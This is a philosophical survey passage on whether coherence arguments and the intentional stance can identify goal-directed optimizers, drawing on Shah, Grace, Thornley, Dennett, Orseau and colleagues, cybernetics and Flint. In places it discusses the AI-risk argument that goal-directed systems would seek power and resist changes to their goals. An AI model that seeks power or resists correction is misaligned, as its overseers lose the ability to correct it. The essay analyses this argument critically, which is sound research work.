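In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that everything maximizes some utility function. He replies to Shah with a condition much like Yudkowsky's, that treating a system as an optimization process must let us predict it more efficiently than treating it as a mechanism.

He imagines sending someone a computer program that predicts the twitching robot's behaviour. One version prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible movement, and picks the movement with the highest utility, where the actual consequences score 1 and any others score 0. The second program is longer and predicts no better. It also can't be used to predict a movement in advance, because nobody can fill in "the actual consequences" until the robot has moved.

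With a chess program, asking what a player who wanted to win would do is usually easier than working through the code by hand.

This test keeps "optimizer" from applying to everything, but it has weaknesses. If "more efficient" means less work for a particular observer, the answer depends on what that observer knows and can calculate. It can also mean that the shortest predictive program treats the system as a maximizer. Fernandez points out that changing the programming language alters this comparison by at most a constant, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that the constant can be arbitrarily large, so the bound is weak for any single system.

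Shah objected that the test covers too many systems if it is meant to identify dangerous ones. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Someone replied in the same discussion that a mouse is an agent too, and that danger grows with the optimization power of the best model of the system. That is reasonable, but it implies that a system can pass the test without being dangerous.

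The test also can't distinguish between the commuter's four explanations, since they all predict the same behaviour. It can support the claim that a system is usefully described as having a target, but it can't show how much of the system's behaviour reflects that target and how much reflects its mistakes.

### From coherence to goals

The argument from coherence starts with dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The tenant who pays a fee for each swap and ends up back in the original flat has followed a dominated strategy. According to the argument, any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow one too. Advanced AI systems won't, the argument goes, so they will maximize expected utility, and will therefore seek power and resist attempts to change their goals.

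Shah objects to the last step. The twitching robot maximizes expected utility and doesn't seek power, so maximizing expected utility can't be what makes a system dangerous. A similar objection applies to the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and somebody mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which a person needlessly stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong but following it wouldn't be catastrophic. The warning is convincing only for functions that are wrong about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, and those functions already look like goals.

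Intelligence alone doesn't make a system goal-directed. A system might predict the world very well and never use its predictions to choose what to do. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a system, but no theorem about rational choice establishes this. He thinks people probably will build goal-directed AI, but he argues that the case for expecting it has to rest on evidence about how people make AI systems.

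Shah grants that the argument works if one adds the premises that an advanced AI system will surely care about something and that what it cares about will probably be simple. But he says that anyone who adds them has "assumed goal-directedness in from the start". He finds it at best questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cares about anything.

### Whether coherence exerts a pressure

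Grace only partly accepts this objection. She agrees that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but thinks it might still make some behaviours more likely. And even if an observer can make a system's behaviour look coherent, the system may not be coherent, because that depends on the preferences it really has.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. An observer could say the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But suppose it contains a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently each time it compares two offers. Then it is wasting money by its own standards,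 which gives it a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor may displace it.

Grace expects such changes to make a system more goal-directed. An assistant that stops wasting money will probably become more effective at what it already did, and is unlikely to start preferring one exact sequence of gym purchases. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans gets less done than it would under any one of them.

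Grace's argument depends on preferences that exist separately from behaviour. To show that these can be real, she describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually. A reader objected that Grace never satisfactorily explains what an internal preference is, and that she comes closest in a footnote, where she defines it by the behaviour it tends to produce. The objection is fair for an unfamiliar machine, because nobody can identify what in it corresponds to the two people in the car.

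She doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. Humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, lists the conditions for a system to reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and it must stand to lose enough to make the fix a priority. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change. A system that likes every trade in a losing cycle could instead conclude that losing money is good.

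In their exchange about her essay, Grace and Shah disagreed less than it had seemed. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, which means having some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence gives a system with weak goals some reason to develop strong ones, though he didn't know how powerful the effect was. He had meant to question the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. The pressure Grace described doesn't affect a system with no goals.

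### Whether avoiding losses requires a utility function

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputed the argument's first premise. He went through the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and found that none established it. Under the best known, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization if and only if they satisfy four axioms. This theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does mention them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

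Thornley doubts the completeness axiom, which requires an agent, for any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent, a small improvement to either option is enough to create a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first once it contains $11. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still be unable to choose if a dollar were added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

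Thornley shows that such an agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Without this rule, it might swap the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either, losing a dollar for nothing. The rule prevents the second swap, because the agent has already given up the egg and likes the egg minus a dollar less. Following the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

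Shah replied in the comments with a short theorem. If an agent will pay to switch from option A to B and from B to C, and nobody can take its money by leading it through a cycle of trades, then it won't pay to switch from C to A. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles in the agent's preferences, which may still have gaps. In the end they agreed about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left out an assumption.

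Thornley's claim that an agent with gaps can't be an expected utility maximizer is compatible with Shah's claim that anything can be, because Thornley's concerns utilities over outcomes and Shah's concerns utilities over histories. The owner might swap the egg for the album today, and on another day, starting with neither, choose the egg minus a dollar over the album. No ranking of the three objects allows both choices and still puts the whole egg above the egg minus a dollar. A utility function over histories can fit both choices and that preference, because the owner's choice depends on what the owner has already turned down. But that kind of function also fits the twitching robot. Defenders of the argument can therefore make either a substantive claim about utility over outcomes, which gaps can make false, or a claim about histories that is always true and predicts nothing.

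### Training as the missing premise

In a recent reply to Shah, Yudkowsky says the objection misunderstands how the argument works. He argues that almost any training environment that grades an AI system on later outcomes will penalize strategies that go round in circles, as the tenant's swaps did, and that natural selection does the same to organisms. He thinks this is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. In his view, an agent could in theory have an elaborate preference for going round in circles, but this doesn't affect his argument.

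Another participant answered that this argument has two parts, first that AI systems will care about outcomes, and second that capable systems that care about outcomes will behave like consistent maximizers. Coherence supports only the second part. Training can make systems care about outcomes, and the participant agreed that developers already train them this way, for example by rewarding a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. But the first part is then a prediction about what developers will do and what their training will produce, and it needs its own evidence.

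The same participant imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market who don't care about ending up with the most play money and want the prices to show numbers they find funny. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Someone replied that those teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded consistently. They can both be right, because losing money removes the teenagers from the market without making them want to be rich. Training goes further than a market because it changes the system that scores poorly. It might produce a system that cares about outcomes in general, or one that has learned to avoid wasteful circles only on the kinds of task its developers graded.

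## Does the intentional stance make optimization depend on the observer?

Yudkowsky and Fernandez count a system as an optimizer only if treating it as one helps somebody predict it. But people differ in what they know and how much they can calculate, so a machine might be an optimizer to its owner and just a mechanism to its engineer. Yudkowsky took his term for treating something as an optimizer, "the intentional stance", from Dennett, who faced the same difficulty about belief and desire.

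### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting how a thing will behave. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the thing's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

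An observer who takes the intentional stance toward a system treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

People take the intentional stance toward one another all the time, and it also works on many other things. We can say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best path to ground but can be tricked into taking the second best, so you can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious to the lightning.

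If lightning qualifies, it's hard to see what doesn't. Dennett imagines that the lectern in his lecture hall is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it wouldn't move and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit. An observer makes the same mistake by naming channel 613 as the radio's target after the radio has stopped there.

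Dennett holds that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but that only someone who adopts the predictive strategy of the intentional stance can discern it. These claims seem to conflict. He reconciles them by arguing that observers choose whether to use the stance, but that choice doesn't determine how well it works. He later compared this to navigation. A sailor off the coast of Maine may steer by a road map of Kansas, but a nautical chart will work better whatever the sailor thinks of it.

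### What makes a pattern real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a way to describe what the successful observer has found. Its example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, except for random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender can instead state the rule and list the exceptions. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, there are nine exceptions, and each takes about ten bits to locate, so the list takes about 90 bits. Even with a quarter of the dots wrong, an efficient code needs only about 730 bits. With half of them wrong, the rule saves no bits.

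On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different eyes might not see the bars in the picture, but the shorter description would still exist.

Under this condition alone, the lectern would again count as an optimizer, because "the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the world" is much shorter than a list of its positions at every second. But "the lectern stays put" is even shorter and predicts the same positions. To exclude the lectern, an observer has to compare the goal-based description with other descriptions as well as with the raw data, and the result can depend on which other descriptions are allowed.

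### Whether full knowledge makes optimization disappear

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky requires that there be no better description of a system that avoids talk of optimization. He calls this condition more epistemic than physical, since it concerns what an observer knows. He accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might therefore not need the intentional stance for humans, because it could model a brain as an engineer models the moving parts of a machine.

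Dennett answered an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick by considering Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. These Martians can predict Wall Street particle by particle, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. Dennett thinks they would still miss an objective pattern in the world they are observing. They could foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while dialling to order 500 shares of General Motors, without seeing that countless other finger movements, or a different broker, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

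He also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will follow a telephone call. A woman confirms with the caller that he is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate every turn and every use of the brakes along the way. Without the idea that people want things, the Martian would be baffled that the human could predict this from so little information.

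A Martian could calculate the alternatives too, by rerunning the physics with different fingers or a different broker, and would get a long list of cases that all end in an order for 500 shares. It could predict every case correctly and still not notice that somebody wanted the shares in each one.

The disagreement with Yudkowsky depends on what "better" means. If it means more accurate, the physical description is always better. Dennett agrees that predictions from the physical stance trump the others, though they usually take too much computation to be practical. If it means shorter, the physical description of a person is usually worse, because it has to include the state of an enormous number of particles. A mind that already knows those states and can calculate without effort gains nothing from describing the person as an optimizer, but that shorter description is still correct. So full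 knowledge can make talk of optimization unnecessary for whoever has it, but it doesn't remove the pattern being described.

Read literally, Yudkowsky's condition makes a person an optimizer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. Dennett found it intolerable that belief could depend on the observer in the same way, and said he wanted to discourage this reading of his work, which his own presentation had sometimes invited. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies his ideas to AI safety, still summarizes him as holding that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. It correctly adds that how well the stance predicts a system for a given observer is objective. But its further claim that a perfectly understood system "stops looking like" an agent is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Dennett's.

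### When the observer has the source code

Programmers can be in the Martians' position, since they can often read the whole system they want to judge. Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, worried that people might train a neural network to earn some reward and unknowingly produce one that optimizes for something else. He wanted a definition of optimization that someone could check against the code before running it. He argued that defining an optimizer as something nobody can usefully predict mechanically doesn't help, because anyone with the code can compute what the program will do.

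One reader answered that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand the mechanism. The reader compared them to bubbles in boiling water, which are born, grow, split and die, and look alive to someone who doesn't know the physics. Filan replied that even if he understood a program completely, down to the physics, and could reproduce it at will, it would still seem to him to be an optimization algorithm. He gave the example of UCB, a standard method for choosing among options whose payoffs are unknown.

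Filan's objection defeats any definition that depends on the observer's ignorance, but not the one in *Real Patterns*. Dennett's example there is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which nothing is hidden. The game is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone can use this rule to predict the future of the grid without error.

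Some arrangements of cells travel across the grid, and in principle a general-purpose computer could be built out of them. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. The computer could play chess against itself. An observer who had worked out which cells stood for which pieces could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction might be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. But even though the observer knows the complete rule for the cells, predicting the move in terms of chess takes far less computation.

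*Real Patterns* still doesn't give what Filan wanted, a procedure for getting from the rule to the chess player. Dennett says that the patterns are there, and that an observer can pick them up if lucky or clever enough to find the right perspective.

### Many situations and one goal

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought the word "stance" made Dennett sound more permissive than he was. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett proposed a stricter rule, which he called the unity condition, that talk of goals is legitimate only when it unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

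Suppose that whenever a sea creature detects a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth. Since one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal gets food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. These occasions share only the fact that the animal could do something to get food, or was in a situation much like one where it could. No description of the stimuli alone would pick out the same occasions, so the observer has to mention food.

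A thermostat fails this test because "If the temperature is below 65 degrees, close the switch" covers everything it does, so talk of what it wants adds nothing. Dennett accepted that the case for attributing beliefs to it was slight. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its beliefs are about heat. He imagined improving it by degrees, with an eye that recognizes shivering people and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer, and found no particular point at which it would start to represent the world. Bennett agreed that the matter is one of degree but held that some things do not qualify at all.

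The unity condition makes goal talk depend less on the observer. One mechanical rule covers a thermostat's behaviour, whether the observer is an engineer who knows the rule or a householder who doesn't. The condition also shows what the Martians missed, which is that the stockbroker's many possible finger movements have only the order they would place in common.

The weak point of Bennett's condition is the idea of a single mechanical explanation. His examples of a single stimulus are a smell and a patch in the visual field. Chess positions that allow checkmate in three moves share no such feature, but a short program can recognize them all. If that program counts as a single mechanical explanation, a chess computer fails the test along with the thermostat. Bennett's examples suggest that it shouldn't count, but the condition needs a rule for deciding such cases.

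### Predicting people who make mistakes

The intentional stance predicts what a rational agent would do, but people are often irrational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. If the boy must be rational, he either believes that a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Most customers would assume that he isn't yet good at sums. In another of Stich's examples, an astronaut can see an asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity and sends the spacecraft into a spin. An ideally rational agent doesn't forget, so we couldn't describe the mistake from the intentional stance.

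In *True Believers*, Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. Elsewhere he suggested that natural selection keeps organisms close to this ideal. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs, which needn't be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and avoids everything similar will hold many false beliefs about what is poisonous, and may live longer because of them.

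Revising downward deals with the boy and the astronaut, but when a prediction fails, the observer must still decide whether the system made a mistake in pursuing the target the observer named or succeeded at something else. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this problem about the commuter who misses her train. Dennett accepts that in some cases of confusion or self-deception there is no fact about exactly what a person believes, but he insists that when and why such cases arise is an objective matter. Stich's objection therefore shows that the stance's predictions depend on an allowance for error that Dennett left informal, but it doesn't show that the stance fails.

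### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the allowance for error explicit and turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A device is a rule that maps what the system has sensed and done to what it does next. An agent has a goal and takes the best action for reaching it, except for some fraction of the time when it takes another. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

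probability that the system is an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour if an agent produced it, and D is its probability if a device did. Each is an average over all the agents or devices under consideration, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand. A large collection of rules therefore gets little credit because one of them happens to fit.

They first apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. For the game-playing computer, they use a network from the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network reacts to each position without looking ahead, and a mechanical description of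 it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, far longer than "it wants to win".

Their experiments used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the contents of the square in front of it, while an agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
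|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The trip to the blue balloon is a partial answer to Stich. The triangle took almost twice as long as it needed, but the agent description still scored much higher than the device description because the calculation considers many possible rates of error. These errors are random, though. A system that made the same mistake every time, like a boy with a faulty method of subtraction, would need a more detailed model. The random walk shows another limitation. Neither description predicted it well, and the device description scored higher partly because the calculation considers only these two.

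In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. If an agent must keep one goal, the odds favour a device by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues also tried a version in which an agent may change its goal, with a probability that falls as the run goes on. For the same path, the odds then favour an agent by about 700 trillion to one. The verdict changed because the observer stopped assuming that an agent's target must persist.

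The result also depends on the starting weights. An observer could consider every possible program and give shorter ones more weight. But a device description can include a small interpreter that runs any agent description, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's length, however long the observation lasts. Penalizing computing time weakens this limit, but it can make everything look like an agent, because the method doesn't count the time agents spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty for the length of an agent's goal, for example by doubling it. They call the final probability subjective and say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Once the observer has chosen the hypotheses and their weights, however, anyone can check the calculation.

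### One behaviour, many agents

In a later paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which systems can be described as agents. They suppose that an observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The observer then imagines a world for the system to act in, which needn't resemble the real one, and a signal that marks success. If no other behaviour would give a better chance of succeeding at least once in that world, the observer may treat the system as believing that it lives there and wanting that success.

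One might expect only some systems to pass. In fact, all of them do, usually in many ways. If success is impossible in the imagined world, for example, every behaviour is equally good, so that world fits anything. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, proved a stronger result for systems that involve no chance. For each of these there is a world in which its behaviour is the only best one. It works like this:

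1. At every step, as long as the system has so far done exactly what it really does, it has a three-in-four chance of success.
2. After a single departure from that behaviour, success becomes impossible for ever.
3. The real system gets endless chances, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A system that departs at the first step gets only one chance and fails a quarter of the time. Any other departure also leaves some risk of failure.

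Interpreting a lectern as an agent resembles constructing a utility function to fit any given policy, but it attributes a belief as well as a goal. On this interpretation, the lectern believes that it will lose everything unless it stays exactly where it is.

Requiring the interpretation to make sense over time doesn't exclude any system either. The requirement could be that the beliefs attributed at one moment lead to those attributed at the next by Bayes' rule. McGregor and colleagues show that this can always be met when the comparison is with every conceivable behaviour. Oddly, the system must update as if it has not yet succeeded, because it cares only about succeeding at least once, so its later actions matter only if it has failed so far.

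They call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts like that of Orseau and colleagues to detect agents from behaviour. If every system is optimal for something, being optimal for something can't distinguish agents from other systems. The theorem doesn't refute the triangle experiments, because they allowed only four goals and a limited set of devices. But it shows that those restrictions were essential, since behaviour alone would not have ruled out any interpretation.

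McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, a way to identify which interpretation is better or more natural. They suspect that the answer lies in a system's limitations. For example, a driver might need to take the second of many identical motorway exits but be unable to remember having passed any. A driver who always turns off leaves at the first exit, and one who never turns off misses them all. The best policy without a memory is to turn off with a probability of one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. A driver with a memory could do better, but an observer who knew that this driver lacked one could recognize the aim behind what would otherwise look like dithering.

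Looking inside the system is another way to add information. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a model of a system's internal states and a problem it might be solving, in which part of the situation is hidden. They then check whether the states can be interpreted as beliefs about the hidden part and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs. The check requires consistency, not a comparison of how well different stances predict. But more than one interpretation can pass this check too.

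Most of the extra interpretations are useless, like the claim that a lectern fears moving, but Dennett thought that two could both be good. In *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Both predict her well enough to make money betting on what she will do, but they sometimes disagree, perhaps about something as serious as whether she will take her own life. When one of them loses a bet, he treats the error as noise that his theory allowed for. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact that makes one theory right, and that the choice between them is then up to the observer. The interpretation would then depend on the observer, but only within narrow limits, because bets based on most theories about Ella would lose money.

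### Situations nobody has seen yet

Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency, but in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* he denied that it can support the argument for AI risk. According to that argument, an AI system will do something new once it is deployed, and this will lead to human extinction. The usual explanation is that the system will be pursuing the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means that using the stance has predicted the system's behavior well so far, this explanation gives no reason to expect the stance to keep working, since no one has tested it in a situation that involved human extinction.

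Another reader replied that one could also require the prediction to hold in new situations. The reader said that building a model that does this would take further assumptions about how the system works and how training shaped it. Shah had already listed such things among the evidence he wanted, so the two disagreed mainly about whether predictions would still be based on the intentional stance or would no longer need it. Dennett's example of the clock full of liquid helium supports Shah's point. Someone could predict the clock accurately for years from the design stance and still need physics to predict what it will do when it freezes.

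A record of past behaviour can support a prediction about new situations only if it is varied enough to distinguish between rival explanations. A triangle that has gone straight to the magenta balloon once might be trying to reach the balloon, or might be following a rule that happens to lead there. An observer could test this by moving the balloon and seeing whether the triangle still goes to it.

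## Can recovery from disturbance identify an optimizer?

An observer can test a supposed target by interfering, for example by moving the balloon. If a system recovers from many such disturbances, it reliably reaches a certain kind of end state, and the observer can learn this without guessing at its beliefs. But a ball in a valley also recovers, which was a problem for the engineers and philosophers who tried to define purpose by recovery in the middle of the twentieth century. When AI researchers took up a similar idea in 2020, several of them chose to count the ball as an optimizer.

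### Torpedoes and negative feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces a short, influential essay to this work. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to say when an animal or machine has a purpose by examining only its inputs and outputs.

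"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. The paper admits that this definition is vague but holds that it still separates some machines from others. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final position. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does behave purposefully, because hitting the ship is a final condition of this kind.

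Negative feedback made the idea more precise. The torpedo detects how far it is off course and steers to reduce the error. If the ship turns, the error grows and the torpedo turns too. By contrast, a frog's strike at a fly is over before a signal could travel from its eye to its muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted the strike as purposeful, but reserved "teleological" for behaviour that the error controls while the behaviour is under way. Teleology was distrusted because it seemed to require a later event, such as the hit, to cause an earlier one, such as the turn, but with feedback the error at each moment causes the turn.

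Feedback explains how a machine can correct itself without a mind, but the observer still has to choose a target. An error is a distance from what Rosenblueth and colleagues call "the final state interpreted as the purpose".

A system with feedback can also fail every time. A machine that overcorrects will swing further with each correction and miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, they are trying to drink the whole time, but the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

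### The cat at the mousehole

Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed the approach in the 1950s and 1960s. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) uses two terms to summarize what their theories share. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is *persistent* if, when disturbed within certain limits, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course. A hunting falcon is plastic because it can reach its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes direction when the prey does.

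Neither term refers to a mind or a designer. Rosenblueth and Wiener later pointed out that a weapon could be organized to kill innocent people even if its designer intended something else. On this kind of theory, the weapon's goal depends on how it behaves, so the designer can be wrong about what it is.

Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, says that Taylor and Israel Scheffler objected mainly to the "black box" assumption that purpose can be judged from the outside. Scheffler's example is a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but an observer on this occasion doesn't see it catch one or overcome any obstacle to doing so.

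What a cat would do in other circumstances doesn't settle whether it is waiting for a mouse. The cat would chase a mouse if one came out, and Sommerhoff had already defined adaptation partly by what would happen in other circumstances. But Scheffler noted that the cat would also go to a bowl of cream within range, even though it isn't waiting for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the cat is waiting for a mouse but would ignore one, because its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. One could say that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing got in the way, but without an independent account of what counts as getting in the way, that claim is trivially true.

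These cases show that having a goal can't simply *mean* recovering from disturbances, but they are a weaker objection to treating recovery as evidence of a goal. Someone who has watched the cat chase mice from that hole all week has good reason to think it is waiting for another.

### Excluding the pendulum

The theory also classifies too many systems as goal-directed. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there if flicked. A pendulum in still air comes to rest at the same point no matter how hard it is pushed. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Nagel recognized it and conceded that if such systems counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the term would be superfluous.

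To solve this, Nagel required that the variables involved be independent. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and swing outward as it speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the two vary together only because somebody connected them. In a pendulum, the displacement determines how strongly gravity pulls the weight back, so the disturbance and the correction are not independent.

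The condition is hard to state in a way that excludes pendulums without also excluding genuine goal-directed systems. If it only requires several independent factors, a pendulum can meet it by having its weight hung from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature, or by having a magnet placed underneath to help gravity. Bedau points out that neither addition gives the pendulum a goal. If the condition requires corrections to be independent of disturbances while the system is working, it excludes genuine cases, such as mammals keeping their blood at about 90% water. Their kidneys remove more water after a drink and their muscles release more after heavy sweating, so the corrections match the disturbances.

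Nagel therefore required independence only when the balance that the system itself creates is set aside. The governor meets this requirement, but Bedau replies that the marble does too. If the bowl is smashed, the marble no longer rolls back when pushed, so the bowl's structure was also creating the balance.

Bedau concludes that a goal-directed system's behaviour must also be beneficial. If an animal had a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ that helped it keep its balance, the object would move exactly like an ordinary marble in a bowl, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its movements were good for the animal. This account works well for organs and instruments, but less well for a faulty cleaning robot that drags rubbish back into the kitchen however often its owner clears it away. The robot's behaviour benefits nobody, but anyone trying to stop it would want to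 know what it was aiming for.

### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018, the AI researcher Filan considered the view that a system optimizes for an objective if the result meets that objective much better than it would if the system were absent or did something random. By this definition, a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle, since the water would otherwise evaporate or spill. Filan thought this was wrong, because a cap is just a rigid object that someone designed to keep water in.

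He granted that the cap is no counterexample to Yudkowsky's version, because calling it a rigid object of a certain shape is simpler than calling it an optimizer. But he was uneasy about relying on this, because he thought an optimizer should still count as one even if it had complicated flaws that anyone could predict from its source code.

So he added the harder case of his liver. Given how the rest of his body works, it's hard to think of anything his liver could do differently that would make him richer, but it seems absurd to say it is optimizing his bank balance.

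One reader suggested that the cap and the liver look like optimizers because optimizers produced them. Filan replied that this wouldn't show what anything is optimizing for, since his liver would still seem to come from something that optimizes his income. He thought a better definition would have to refer to a system's internal workings.

Another reader saw a difference in behaviour between an ordinary bottle cap and a superintelligent one with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. The superintelligent cap would stay on in a much wider range of circumstances, and people might never get it off.

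### Flint's definition

Flint's definition depends on the same difference. In *The ground of optimization*, an *optimizing system* has three features:

1. There is a set of starting states, the basin of attraction, from any of which the system tends to move towards certain end states.
2. Those end states, the target set, are few compared with the states in the basin.
3. The system keeps moving towards the same target set when something disturbs it along the way.

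Flint counts everything involved as part of the system. He imagines sealing a team of builders in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and reasons to do the work. The contents of the chamber tend to change until they include a house. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. But if the intruder scrambles the atoms so thoroughly that no builders remain, no house will be built. The system has then left its basin, and Flint says it has died.

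Requiring recovery from disturbance makes it harder to invent a target after the event. Someone who says that the radio was aiming for channel 613 has to predict that it will return to 613 after somebody turns the dial. If the dial stays wherever people leave it, the claim is false.

### The square-root program

Flint's main example is the program that finds √2 by reducing (x² − 2)². The slope is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.001 each new estimate is:

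new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates fall back to √2. Most programs can't recover like this. Overwriting a variable in a running web server would probably crash it or produce a wrong result.

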